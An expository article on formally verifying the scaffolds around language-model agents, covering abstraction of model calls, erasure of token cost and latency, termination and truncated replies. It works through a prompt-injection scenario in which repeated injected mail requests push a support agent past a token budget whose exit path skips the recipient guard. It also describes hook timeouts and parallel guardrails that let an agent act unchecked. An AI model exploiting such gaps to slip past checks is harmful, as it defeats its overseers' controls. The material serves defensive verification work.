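# Size, token cost and latency in the verification of programs that call language models

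## How a model call becomes an arbitrary value in a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a program has a stated property on every run. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied it to programs that call a large language model (LLM), such as assistants that read mail, look things up and act through other software. Most of such a program is ordinary code, called the scaffold, which builds the text for the model, sends it, interprets the reply and acts on it. The model is the hard part for a proof, and a common solution is to assume nothing about it. Each call may return any value, and the proof must show that the scaffold behaves well for every one. This treatment, called a value-only abstraction, represents the content of a reply but not its length, price or arrival time.

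### Tokens, context and the agent loop

An LLM handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. It generates text autoregressively, meaning one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software that runs the model picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The cycle stops when the software picks a special end token or the output reaches a cap set by the caller, so the length of the reply is not fixed beforehand. A thirty-page reply takes much longer than a one-word reply because it requires more repetitions of the cycle.

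All the text that the model receives in one call is its context. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, a stretch of working that precedes the visible answer. Providers usually bill for these and often hide them from the caller. Prices are per token, as a rule with a higher rate for output than for input, so that (discounts aside) a call costs

```
input price × tokens in the context  +  output price × tokens generated
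```

with the reasoning tokens in the second term. The scaffold can work out the first term before it sends anything. The second is unknown until the reply is complete.

An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The scaffold sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, which are functions such as a database search or a mail sender. The model outputs a sequence of tokens whose structure shows whether it is an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself. The application decides whether to execute the request, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. On every round the scaffold turns the whole conversation into a single prompt, so the context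 grows during the run.

### A support-mail agent

Suppose a company answers customer mail with a loop of this kind. Each incoming mail opens a ticket, and the agent may search the order database and send mail. It makes up to 20 model calls per ticket and resends the whole conversation with each call. This limit is realistic, since *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) includes a production configuration for a coding assistant with the same maximum number of steps.

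```
author  := address of the ticket's author, from the ticket record
history := [instructions, text of the ticket]
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply := model(history)
    append reply to history
    if reply requests send_mail(to, body):
        if to = author:  send the mail;  result := "sent"
        else:            result := "blocked"
    else if reply requests search(query):
        result := matching rows of the order database
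    else:
        stop, and file reply as the closing note
    append result to history
```

The comparison `to = author` is the guard. The agent needs it because a stranger wrote the ticket, and the text can contain instructions meant for the model, which is called a prompt injection. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant summarising a user's recent mail, where one message contains an instruction to forward the top item in the mailbox to an outside address. Filters catch some of these messages but can't guarantee that they catch them all. The guard should prevent the support agent from writing to anyone but the author, and a proof can establish that it does.

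### Why the reply becomes an opponent's choice

When a program calls an ordinary library function, a verifier puts the function's specification in place of the call. For example, a proof can use the fact that a sorting routine returns the same items in ascending order, without examining the routine's code. No comparable specification exists for a language model. Costa and colleagues write that models behave in "weakly specified ways". *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) explains that the output depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the state of the sampling process, none of which provides useful information to tools that analyse program text. People also mostly express what they want from a reply in plain language, and translating that into a formal requirement is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic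 review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of LLM translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Verifiers therefore use demonic nondeterminism, a technique much older than LLMs. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (Mamouras, 2016) describes it as a way to model influences outside the program's control, such as thread scheduling, a sensor reading, or a user who may act as an adversary. In the imagined game, an angel tries to satisfy the specification and a demon tries to falsify it. The program is correct only if the specification holds whatever the demon picks.

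Demonic nondeterminism is also useful when nothing random happens but the verifier has too little information. Mamouras gives the example of an integer whose sign is the only thing known. Adding 1 to it is deterministic, but if the integer is negative, the result may be negative or zero, and a proof that uses only signs must allow for both. A call to an LLM is the extreme case, since the verifier has no information about the outcome and must allow for every possible one.

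Verification languages have a statement for the purpose, named `havoc`. In *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for exchanging verification tasks, `havoc x` overwrites the variable x with a fresh value, and all such choice counts as demonic. The proof rule is short. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023) gives its classical form as

```
wp[havoc x](B)  =  ∀x. B
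```

where wp, the weakest precondition, is the least that must be true before a statement for B to be true after it. If x is about to receive an arbitrary value, B has to hold for every value of x.

In the support agent, `havoc reply` replaces `reply := model(history)`. This replacement is sound, meaning that whatever one proves of the simplified program is true of the real one, because the proof already covers any reply the real model returns. This holds even if the company switches to a different model or an attacker uses an injection that nobody has thought of yet. Metere likewise treats the LLM as an adversarial oracle. His one structural requirement is that the surrounding system can intercept every tool call before it takes effect.

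This limits the proof to what the scaffold enforces by itself. Some possible reply makes the support agent send gibberish, so no proof of this kind can show that the customer gets a correct answer. Proving more requires an assumption about the model. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets its postcondition. This is closer to assuming the best case than the worst. The proof shows that a workflow fits together provided each step succeeds, and a separate check of the actual run looks for a step that did not. This seems to help with design. Across a set of coding and paper-reading tasks, workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed it by 11.94 percent on average. The assumption is worthless against an attacker, who is trying to make a step fail.

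*BEAVER* (2025) instead examines the model itself, which most researchers consider infeasible at the scale of current models. It explores the tree of possible outputs token by token and computes sound bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt satisfies a property. But the prompt must be known in advance, and the support agent's prompts will contain text that customers have not written yet.

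### The guard holds for every reply

The claim is that every email the agent sends goes to the author of the ticket. Let S be the list of recipients so far, and let I be the statement that `author` holds the address from the ticket record and that every entry of S equals `author`.

Before the loop S is empty and the first line has just set `author`, so I is true. Now suppose I is true at the start of some round. By the rule for `havoc`, it is enough to show that the rest of the round preserves I for every possible reply, and the program distinguishes only a few cases:

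- The reply requests `send_mail` with `to = author`. S gains one entry, and that entry equals `author`.
- The reply requests `send_mail` with any other address. The guard blocks it and S stays as it was.
- The reply requests a search. Searching sends no mail, so S stays as it was.
- The reply is anything else, including nonsense. The loop stops without sending mail.

No case assigns to `author`, so I is true after the round and, by induction, after any number of rounds. These cases cover every reply, including the real model's, which completes the proof.

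The argument depends on three facts about the scaffold, rather than the model, that a reviewer should check. Mail must leave the program only through the guarded branch. The author's address must come from the ticket record, never from the message text or the model. The mail library must deliver only to the address that the guard compared; a library that added recipients from the message body would break the first case.

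Costa and colleagues use the same pattern in their planning loop, which checks a policy immediately before each tool call and aborts the run if the check fails. The support agent instead continues after a blocked email, but this difference does not affect the proof.

The argument does not use the number 20 from the program or the length of a reply.

### Three definitions of a model call

Published systems build this freedom into the type of a model call, that is, into the formal statement of what goes in and what comes out. In FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, a model M is a function

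```
M : Msg* × F*  →  ToolCall F str*  |  Assistant str
```

from a list of messages and a list of tool declarations to one of two results, a request for a tool with strings as arguments or an answer to the user. A string here is any finite sequence of tokens. For their security theorem the authors assume that M is deterministic, so that the same conversation always yields the same reply. They assume nothing about which reply that is.

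Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, keep the randomness. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents, and a model enters it as a weight function

```
weight : List String → String → ℝ≥0      with  Σ_r weight(c)(r) ≤ 1  for every c
```

that gives the probability of reply r after conversation c. The expression `recv` draws a reply, appends it to the conversation, parses it as a piece of program and runs the result. The proofs place no condition on what the parser may produce from a hostile reply. When the system runs for real, a network request to a live model takes the place of the draw. From the standpoint of the proofs, which the authors wrote in the proof assistant Lean, that request is just one fixed function among all the functions over which the theorems quantify. "For every reply" has become "for every model", and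 the main security theorem, on keeping secrets out of public results, holds in that generality.

The third system, λ_A, is a typed calculus for describing how agents fit together. Liu gives a model call with system prompt p and model settings θ the plainest type of all:

```
lam p θ : Str → Str
```

A model call takes a string and returns a string. The calculus covers only calls at temperature 0, where sampling has no randomness and the prompt determines the reply. The production configuration with the 20 steps uses a temperature of 0.7, so the calculus does not strictly cover it. This hardly matters for the proof that well-typed agents never run into undefined behaviour, which relies on the result being a string and apparently on nothing else.

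A fixed but unknown function allows slightly fewer behaviours than `havoc`, which may give different replies to the same prompt. This difference disappears within a run of an agent loop, where each call sends a longer conversation than the one before. No prompt repeats, so an arbitrary function can produce any sequence of replies that `havoc` could. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) take a similar view for a different reason in *Language-Based Agent Control*. They model the LLM as an arbitrary computable function, leave out nondeterminism as irrelevant to the properties they prove, and note that a wrapper that caches replies would make calls deterministic where needed. In their system, a call returns either a program of the required type or nothing.

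None of the three call types has a field for token count, price or duration, and neither does the one that Zhou and colleagues use. The LLMbda interpreter has a step budget, but it limits only the interpreter's own steps, and a reply of any length arrives in a single lookup. Liu proves a bound on the cost of a whole loop, but takes the cost of each call as a number given from outside the calculus.

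The types omit most of the time a run takes. Liu measured the overhead of the scaffold at 2 to 11 microseconds per operation, against a typical 1 to 3 seconds for a model call. A call therefore takes at least 90,000 times as long as the code around it, yet the formal semantics assigns it no duration. Zhou and colleagues report that on a standard set of agent tasks their system took about three times as long as CaMeL, an earlier design in which the model writes one program at the start. The extra time goes mainly into additional model calls. Their soundness theorem would hold however large this slowdown was.

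## Which proofs survive when cost and time are left out

The proof that the support agent writes only to the ticket's author covers every possible reply, but it is about a simplified program in which model calls use no tokens and take no time. The result may not hold for the program the company runs, where calls do both. Whether it holds depends on what the property is about and on how the scaffold uses its token meter and clock.

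### Runs with and without costs

A run of the real program is a sequence of events, each with a value, a cost and a time. Erasing the costs and times leaves only the values:

```
real run      r     =  (v₁, c₁, t₁), (v₂, c₂, t₂), (v₃, c₃, t₃), …
erased run    e(r)  =  v₁, v₂, v₃, …
```

A value here is the content of an event, such as the text of a reply, the rows that a search returned, or the recipient and body of an email. If the model's first reply requests a search, uses 900 tokens and arrives after 2 seconds, erasure keeps the request and drops both numbers. *A metalanguage for cost-aware denotational semantics* (2022) applies the same operation to single results, by projecting a pair of cost and value to the value.

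Soundness can now be stated relative to what someone observes. For an observer who sees only values, the value-only abstraction is sound if every real run, once erased, is a run that the abstract program could also have produced:

```
{ e(r) : r is a run of the real program }  ⊆  { runs of the abstract program }
```

The abstract program may have many more runs, including some with replies that no model would give. The extra runs make a property harder to prove, but they cannot make a proof wrong.

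Compiler verification has the same problem, because machine code has features that the source language lacks. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, call a compiler correct if every run of the compiled program has a related run of the source program. The relation determines which properties proved of the source program carry over to the compiled one. In one of their examples, a run of the compiled program is a source run paired with the time it took, and the relation ignores the time. The situation here is nearly the same, except that each event has its own time, whereas their example has one total for the run.

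Designers of real-time systems also start from an untimed specification and add time later. *Refining Timing Uncertainty from Logical Time Specification to Operation* (2026) requires that timed runs, with the added clocks removed, be valid runs of the untimed specification. The requirement always holds in that setting because the timed version only adds constraints, which can only remove runs. It can fail for a scaffold, which may react to a late reply by doing something that the untimed program never does, and so add a run.

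### The erasure argument

A safety property forbids some event or state that nothing later can undo, such as a mail to a stranger. Any violation therefore shows up in some finite beginning of the run. Suppose a verifier has proved a safety property P for every abstract run. P also holds for every real run if five premises are true:

1. Every call returns.
2. The scaffold can store and process every value that a call returns.
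3. The scaffold never branches on cost or time.
4. Nothing relevant in the outside world changes during a call.
5. P does not mention resources.

The real program's state consists of its variables (x), the part of the outside world that it reads and writes (w), and a meter (m) that holds the tokens spent and the time. The abstract program's state has only x and w. The claim is that after n steps of any real run, the abstract program has a run with the same n values that ends with the same x and w.

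For n = 0 the claim is true, because both programs start with the same variables and the same world. Now suppose it is true for n. The next step of the real run is one of two kinds:

- An ordinary step, such as an assignment or a comparison. The scaffold chooses it by looking at x and w and never at m (premise 3), and has room to carry it out (premise 2). The abstract program takes the same step with the same result.
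- A model call. It returns some value v (premise 1), the scaffold stores v (premise 2), and the world is still w when v arrives (premise 4). The abstract program has `havoc reply` at this point, which permits every value, so it can choose v and reach the same x and w.

The claim therefore holds for every n. Tool calls take time too, and the premises have to hold for them in the same way.

Suppose some real run violated P. The violation would be visible after a finite number of steps, and because P depends only on values (premise 5), the matching abstract run would contain it too. But the verifier has shown that no abstract run violates P, so no real run does.

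### A small failure for each premise

Suppose a line after the support agent's loop marks the ticket as handled. The loop runs for at most 20 rounds, so the abstract program provably reaches that line. If the third call never returns, the real program never reaches it, and the ticket stays open.

This failure concerns something that should eventually happen, so it does not violate a safety property. Safety properties do not strictly need the first premise. A run that stops partway has produced the beginning of an abstract run, and if the whole abstract run contains no forbidden event, neither does its beginning. Abate and colleagues treat exhausted resources this way. Their compiled program may stop at any point with a resource-limit event, and safety properties of the source still yield safety properties of the compiled program. The correctness theorem of CakeML, a verified compiler, has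 this form. The proof does not cover a program that catches the failure and continues, because the run has to end there.

Storage can fail without ending the run. Suppose the agent logs each reply before acting on it. The abstract program has no limit on the log's size, and a proof shows that the log contains the full text of every mail sent. The real log stores at most 64,000 characters per reply and silently cuts off the rest. After a reply of 70,000 characters, the customer receives a mail whose last part is missing from the log.

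The original proof about recipients can fail if the ticket record changes during a model call. Part of its invariant is that `author` holds the address in the ticket record. The program copies that address once, before the loop. If the customer corrects the address in the record while the model is generating a reply, the copy is out of date when the reply arrives. The guard checks the recipient against the copy, so it allows mail to the old address. The proof holds for the abstract program because a call there takes no time, so nobody can edit the record during it.

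The property "no run uses more than 100,000 tokens" illustrates the fifth premise. Two real runs can contain the same visible replies and actions while one uses 20,000 tokens and the other 300,000, because the model generated more hidden reasoning tokens in the second. Erasure maps both to the same abstract run, so no proof about abstract runs can distinguish them. Abate and colleagues give a general test that selects the abstract runs whose every possible real counterpart has the desired property. For "no mail goes to a stranger", the test selects exactly the abstract runs that have the property, because adding a time to a run doesn't change who receives mail. For "the run ends within ten seconds", it selects none, because every abstract run has a possible real counterpart that takes eleven seconds.

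Secrecy needs a sixth premise, that the observer cannot see cost or time. It requires that two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the observer. Suppose the agent sends every customer the same acknowledgement by email, but first makes an extra model call for those whom the database marks as suspected of fraud. The emails are identical, but marked customers get theirs after 6 seconds instead of 3, so a customer who times the reply can tell whether they are marked. Abate and colleagues show that, when time is added as above, a correct compiler preserves secrecy only against attackers who cannot measure execution time.

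The problem is much older than LLMs. Svenningsson and Sands (2009), in *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification*, discuss a cryptographic routine that computes the right answer but does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the secret key, so its running time reveals how many 1s the key contains. They record each branch decision in an ordinary program variable, which in effect restores the information that erasure removed and lets standard verification tools reason about it.

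### A budget check that skips the guard

The remaining premise, that the scaffold never branches on cost or time, is the easiest to violate with good intentions. Suppose the company wants to limit spending to 50,000 tokens per ticket. A developer adds a counter and an early exit. Since the company has already paid for the last reply, the exit path delivers any mail that the reply contains, so that the money is not wasted:

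```
spent := 0
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply, cost := model(history)
    spent := spent + cost
    append reply to history
    if spent > 50000:
        if reply requests send_mail(to, body):  send the mail
        stop
    … the rest of the round as before, including the guard …
```

The exit path does not compare `to` with `author`, and a verifier who uses the value-only abstraction will probably miss this. With costs erased, `spent` stays at 0, so the test never succeeds and the exit path is dead code. Removing the budget lines as bookkeeping has the same effect. In both cases the earlier induction succeeds, and the verifier concludes that every mail goes to the author.

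Suppose a ticket contains an injected instruction to write to an outside address, and each call uses 4,000 tokens. The guard blocks the first attempt and the loop continues, as designed, so the model tries again. After 12 blocked attempts the run has used 48,000 tokens. The 13th call brings the total to 52,000, the program takes the exit path, and the mail goes out. This violates the property that every recipient equals `author`, even though that property does not involve tokens or money. The attacker does not need to know the budget, only to have the model repeat the request.

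Verifiers already have rules for ghost code that would catch this. Ghost code consists of variables and statements that exist only for the proof, and *Predictable Verification using Intrinsic Definitions* (2024) lists the conditions for deleting it safely. Ghost variables must not influence ordinary ones, ghost loops must terminate, and a conditional that tests a ghost variable may contain only ghost code. A tool can check without running the program that ghost code never affects the real code. If the verifier declares `spent` a ghost variable, it rejects the budget check, because the check's body sends mail, which is not ghost code.

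*A cost-aware logical framework* (Niu, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) builds the same separation into a programming language, calf. A program in calf incurs costs but cannot read them, and any function from pure cost information to pure behaviour is constant. One can therefore prove that insertion sort and merge sort behave the same while still distinguishing their costs. A successor, *Decalf* (2023), has a switch that sets every cost to 0 when a proof concerns behaviour alone. Erasing costs is always safe in such a language, but this is of limited use for a scaffold with a budget, because a budget check branches on cost.

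A more practical option is to keep the branch and let the opponent decide whether the program takes it. The verifier replaces `spent > 50000` with an arbitrary true-or-false value. The proof must then cover the exit path in every round, and it correctly fails. The company can repair the program by moving the guard into the only function that can send mail. The proof then succeeds for any budget, but it still cannot show that the program stops when the money runs out.

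Deployed agent software has branches that depend on time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users install hooks, which are checks that run before a tool call and can block it. A hook may call a tool on a separate server. According to Anthropic's documentation, if that server is still connecting, Claude Code waits for a limited time, after which the hook produces a non-blocking error and execution continues. A proof that treats such a hook as an instantaneous function therefore omits the case in which the server does not connect in time and the agent acts unchecked.

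Time can also change the order of events. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checks on the user's input that by default run in parallel with the agent, so the model may already have run tools by the time a check fails. Another setting makes the agent wait for the check. OpenAI recommends the parallel mode when low latency matters more than avoiding speculative work. This trade-off is reasonable, but a proof that models the check as a step before the agent applies only to the waiting mode.

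Some limits still appear in the abstract program. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a maximum number of turns, after which the software raises an error or lets a handler supply a different final answer. The abstract program can count turns, so a proof can cover what happens when the limit is reached. A reviewer should still check whether the substitute answer passes through the same output checks as an ordinary one. A similar handler for a token limit would be missing from the abstract program, which doesn't count tokens.

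### Why FIDES ignores repeated queries

FIDES disregards the number of model calls in its definition of a task. The system's possible actions are querying the model, calling a tool, and finishing with an answer. Costa and colleagues define a task as a user's request together with a list of tools and a set of possible starting datastores, which hold the data that tools read and write. For each starting datastore, the task determines the set of finite action sequences that solve it. Because model queries don't affect whether the task is complete, the definition allows any number of them between the other actions.

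One example is a request to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. A solution needs one tool call to read the emails, one to send the message, and a final answer. A planner, which chooses the next action, might query the model three times or 3,000 times, and either sequence would solve the task.

This is the right definition for comparing planners by the tasks that each can complete securely, because completion depends on the final answer and the final state of the datastore. In the paper's formal semantics, a query replaces the latest message with the model's reply and leaves the datastore unchanged. If the definition fixed the number of queries, a planner that asked the model to double-check its work would fail a task it had in fact completed, and the comparison would partly measure how often planners consult the model. The paper also examines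 whether one fixed series of tool calls and one final answer can solve a task for every starting datastore, and for this it again removes the queries first.

Two of the premises follow from the same rule: every query returns, because the model is a function, and the datastore cannot change while the model is working.

The definition also leaves out cost. At one cent per query, the first planner in the example spends 3 cents on queries and the second spends 30 dollars, with no difference in the result. A solution must be finite, so a planner that queries the model forever does not solve the task, but all finite numbers of queries count equally. Costa and colleagues themselves list higher operating costs among the possible goals of an attacker, who might make an agent take more turns than it needs. An attack that only adds queries turns one solution of the task into another, so the definition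 cannot represent the harm.

The erasure is also slightly uneven. FIDES can consult a second, isolated model through a tool, and these consultations stay in the sequence because the definition counts them as tool calls. The paper acknowledges that they add latency and tokens, and leaves efficiency to future work.

### The objection that resources are a separate requirement

One could reply that cost and time are just another requirement, so one proof can show that the program does the right thing and a separate analysis can show that it stays within its cost and time limits. Mannucci and Thuro (2025) make a similar division in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, observing that formal methods typically certify "what holds, not what it costs". Their type system computes an upper bound on a program's resource use alongside its type. One of their motivating examples is a car's braking system that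 must produce its result within 10 milliseconds.

In their calculus, evaluating a program gives a value and a cost, and no evaluation rule uses the cost to determine the value. The main theorem covers programs without recursion, all of which terminate. The calculus also has no outside world that could change during a computation. The conditions for separating cost from value therefore hold by construction.

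A scaffold has to ensure that the premises hold. Premises 1 to 4 concern functional correctness. Their failures left a ticket open, cut a log short, sent one email to an outdated address and sent another to a stranger. A customer could complain about any of these, whatever the run cost. The objection is correct about the fifth premise, because a limit on the bill needs its own argument, which a value-only proof never claimed to supply.

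The company also cannot complete the two analyses independently and then combine them. The usual way to meet a spending requirement is to add a limit to the program, and that limit can break a functional guarantee. The support agent could originally overspend, but it wrote only to the author. Adding a limit gave better control over spending but allowed the agent to send mail to other people. The functional proof therefore has to cover the program with its limits included.

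## Replies with no limit on length

The length of a reply is a property of its text, so it remains when costs and times are erased from a run. A value-only proof can therefore refer to length. But `havoc reply` sets no limit on length. Every reply is finite, but for every length there is a longer reply, which weakens what a proof of termination establishes.

### A countdown with no fixed bound

Suppose the support agent asks the model how many old orders to check and then checks that many:

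```
n := the whole number in model(history)
while n > 0:
    check one more order
    n := n − 1
```

The loop always stops, because n starts as some whole number and falls by 1 on each pass. But no fixed number bounds its steps. A limit of a million, for example, is too low if the reply is "1000001". Such a choice of n is called unbounded nondeterminism, because the program is certain to get a value but the possible values have no upper limit. A loop that reads a reply one character at a time behaves the same way, even if the reply contains no number, with the length of the reply in place of n.

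The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1982), in *On weak and strong termination*, distinguished two things that a termination proof can show. Weak termination means that the computation cannot go on forever. Strong termination means that it will have ended within a stated amount of time. His example has almost the structure of an agent loop:

```
x, y := X, Y
do  x > 0  →  x, y := x − 1, any natural number
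 ▯  y > 0  →  y := y − 1
od
```

On each pass the program runs one of the lines whose condition is true, and it stops when neither condition is true. Here x is the number of model calls left, and y is the part of the latest reply still to be processed. With X = 20 the program makes 20 calls, and each resets y to an arbitrary number, so the program terminates weakly but not strongly.

Dijkstra adds that the converse also holds. If a program that terminates weakly but not strongly is made to count its own steps, the final count is an arbitrary number with no upper limit. A terminating program without a step bound must therefore contain an unbounded choice.

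### Why Dijkstra excluded such choices

In *A Discipline of Programming* (1976), Dijkstra had kept unbounded choices out of his programming language altogether. His manuscript *On non-determinacy being bounded* contains the argument. He first proves that every statement S in the language has a property called continuity. Take a sequence of conditions C₀, C₁, C₂, … in which each implies the next. If S is certain to end with at least one of them true, then there is a single condition in the sequence that S is certain to make true:

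```
wp(S, ∃r. C_r)  =  ∃s. wp(S, C_s)
```

This holds because a choice in his language has finitely many branches. Each branch has an index that is large enough, and the largest of these indices works for all of them. With infinitely many branches, there may be no largest index.

Suppose that S sets x to any positive integer, and let C_r be the condition 0 ≤ x < r. The left side is true, since x always gets some value. The right side is false, since it requires one number s that exceeds every possible x. Therefore, no program in the language can do what S does.

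Dijkstra tries to write a program that can set x to any positive integer and always stops. His first attempt is a loop that repeatedly either adds 1 to x or stops. It can produce any positive integer, but it may also keep adding forever. He then adds a limit N, which forces the loop to stop but also limits how large x can be.

A language model generates text in the same way, adding a token or ending the reply on each cycle. Without a cap, a reply can be any length or never end, whereas a capped reply always ends at or before the cap. `havoc` over all strings describes a third kind of call, which always returns but can return a reply of any finite length. It is still sound for a capped call, but it allows replies longer than the cap, so the proof no longer gives a step bound.

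Dijkstra was glad of the exclusion for two reasons. Without it, his formal definition of a loop would have failed to recognise that some loops always terminate. A machine would also have had to choose among infinitely many possibilities in a finite time, which he thought nobody could implement. He showed in *The equivalence of bounded nondeterminacy and continuity* (1982) that bounded choice, continuity and the agreement of weak with strong termination always occur together.

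Dijkstra and Scholten call the exclusion unsatisfactory in the preface to *Predicate Calculus and Program Semantics* (1990) and say they began to remedy it in 1982. Modern verification languages allow `havoc x`, which can set x to any integer, however large. This is essentially the statement that the 1976 language could not express.

### Counting down from infinity

The usual way to prove that a loop stops is to assign a whole number to each state and show that the number falls on every pass. *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment* (Apt and Plotkin, 1986) shows why this fails for a program that sets y to an arbitrary number and then counts y down to zero. Once y is chosen, it can serve as this number, but no whole number is large enough for the state before the choice, because the program may always pick a larger y.

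Ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, up to ω·2 and beyond. Infinitely many numbers lie below ω, but any step down from ω lands on a whole number, from which only finitely many steps down remain. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Apt and Plotkin attach ω to the state before the choice and y to the states after it. This value falls on every pass, so the loop eventually stops.

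The blog post *The road to epsilon-zero* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026) illustrates the same idea with a version of Nim, a game in which two players take beans from piles. This version adds green tokens, which a player may remove from a pile and replace with any number of beans. The game still always ends, but one can say in advance how long it might last only if all the piles contain nothing but beans.

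For the agent loop, a suitable measure is ω·r + y, where r is the number of calls left and y is the number of characters left to process. It starts at ω·20 if no reply has arrived yet. In practice, a verifier can use the pair (r, y) and compare r first. Filliâtre's *An example from EWD 673* does this for Dijkstra's program in the verification tool Why3, where the measure takes one short annotation. Why3 then proves that the loop ends, but not within how many steps. An engineer who sees only the verdict "terminates" cannot tell whether the tool has also proved a limit on the number of steps.

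If the model also chose the number of rounds, the measure would have to start at a larger ordinal, ω². Apt and Plotkin prove that termination proofs for programs with such choices need exactly the recursive ordinals. A recursive ordinal is the height of a tree that has no infinite path and that a computer program can describe. No single recursive ordinal is large enough for every program. Apt and Plotkin also show that deciding whether such a program always stops is much harder than the ordinary halting problem.

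### What an output cap restores

By Kőnig's lemma (1927), a tree with infinitely many nodes, each with finitely many children, contains an infinite path. So if every path is finite and each node has finitely many children, the tree is finite and has a longest path.

Draw all the runs of a scaffold from one starting state as a tree that branches at each model call. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the output cap is L, one call has at most

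```
1 + V + V² + … + V^L
```

possible replies. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a cap of 16,384 tokens, this is about 10^81,920, which is enormous but finite. If every run ends, the lemma then provides a longest run, and its length bounds all the others. Weak termination has become strong termination. The other inputs need limits as well. A database search that may return any number of rows is another unbounded choice.

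A bound exists by the lemma, but it may be too large to be useful. It is reasonable for a loop that reads each reply once, since 20 calls capped at 16,384 tokens each return at most 327,680 tokens. The cap hardly helps with the loop that checks old orders, because even a short reply can set n to a ten-digit number, and the loop would then run billions of checks. That loop needs a separate limit on n.

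### How often long replies occur

One might expect extreme lengths to be too rare to matter. Suppose each generated token ends the reply with probability 0.001, independently of the others. Then

```
mean length             =  1 / 0.001       =  1,000 tokens
P(length > n)           =  0.999^n
P(length > 10,000)      =  0.999^10,000    ≈  0.000045
```

A reply can have any finite length with positive probability, though the probability that it never ends is zero. A company that makes a million calls a month can expect about 45 replies a month that are more than ten times the average length.

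The proofs for *BEAVER*, the verifier that bounds the probability of acceptable replies, assume that the probability of generating n tokens without an end token tends to zero as n grows. In the example this probability is 0.999^n, so the condition holds. A cap also satisfies the condition, because the probability is zero once n reaches the cap.

Reply lengths from real models can have much heavier tails than in the example. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, had ten models write programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and estimated how much visible working each reply contained besides the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 111 tokens of working over 1,774 replies, and 95 percent of the replies had no more than 239. The longest had 15,620, close to the cap of 16,384. If the working had the same average length but a constant probability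 of ending at each token, the chance of a reply containing that much would be about 1 in 10^61. The average is therefore a poor guide to the longest reply, and assuming a constant probability of stopping is probably far too optimistic.

### When processing costs grow faster than length

A long reply next reaches the code that has to read it, and the work of reading can grow much faster than the text.

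A scaffold might look for JSON, a common text format for structured data, by scanning ahead from each opening brace for the matching closing brace. If a reply consists of n opening braces and nothing else, every scan runs to the end of the text, and the scans take about n²/2 steps in total. A reply of 60,000 braces is 60 times as long as a reply of 1,000 but takes about 3,600 times as many steps, 1.8 billion instead of 500,000.

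Matching text against a regular expression, a search pattern, can be far slower. The pattern `^(a+)+$` matches one or more groups of the letter a. Given 30 a's followed by an exclamation mark, a simple backtracking matcher may try all 2^29 (about 537 million) ways of dividing the letters into groups before it gives up, and each further letter doubles the number. An output cap doesn't prevent this, because 31 characters are enough to cause it. The remedy is a different pattern or a matching method whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

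Rapid growth also affects averages. If processing time is multiplied by a factor c for every token, its average in the earlier example is

```
Σ  c^n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1)      over n = 1, 2, 3, …
```

The terms shrink only if c × 0.999 is less than 1. If processing time grows by slightly more than 0.1 percent per token, the average processing time is infinite, even though every reply is finite and the average reply has only 1,000 tokens. A cap on reply length makes the average processing time finite, but it can still be very large.

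A long reply can also exhaust memory. Many parsers call themselves once for each level of nesting, and each call uses stack space, so a reply of 100,000 opening brackets may crash the scaffold. The scaffold should check the length of a reply before any other code processes it and before adding it to the history that every later model call resends. Once the length has a limit, a conventional proof can bound the number of steps the parser takes.

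Long replies can change which value the scaffold extracts. In Yao's first experiment, the software searched each reply for a block of JSON and kept only the first one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote a draft and then a correction, so the software tested the draft and discarded the correction. The model produced more than one block in 53.9 percent of its replies, and as many as 13 in a single reply. Keeping the last block would avoid this, but if the reply was cut off at the cap, the last complete block might be a draft that the model was about to replace.

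### Truncated replies

A cap restores the step bound, but it also changes the set of values that a call can return. A reply that reaches the cap may stop in the middle of a word, a number or a tool request:

```
complete:    {"tool": "send_mail", "to": "ann@example.com", "body": "Your parcel left today."}
truncated:   {"tool": "send_mail", "to": "ann@example.com", "body": "Your par
```

If the verifier assumed only that the call returns some string, the proof also covers a truncated reply, since a truncated string is still a string. In the support agent, a truncated request reaches the last branch of the loop, so the agent stops, files the partial request as its closing note, and sends the customer no mail. This is a bad result, but the guarantee about recipients still holds.

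Verifiers often assume more, for example that every reply fits a schema, which lists the fields a value must have and the type of each. A reply truncated by the length cap does not fit the schema, so the real program has a run that the abstract program lacks, and the abstraction is unsound. The type of a model call in FIDES has this gap because it allows only a complete tool request or an answer to the user. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, a call returns a program of the required type or nothing, which covers truncation if the implementation reports a truncated reply as nothing. Restricting the model to tokens that keep the text consistent with the schema does not solve the problem, because it ensures only that the text is the beginning of a valid value, and the reply may still reach the cap before the value is complete.

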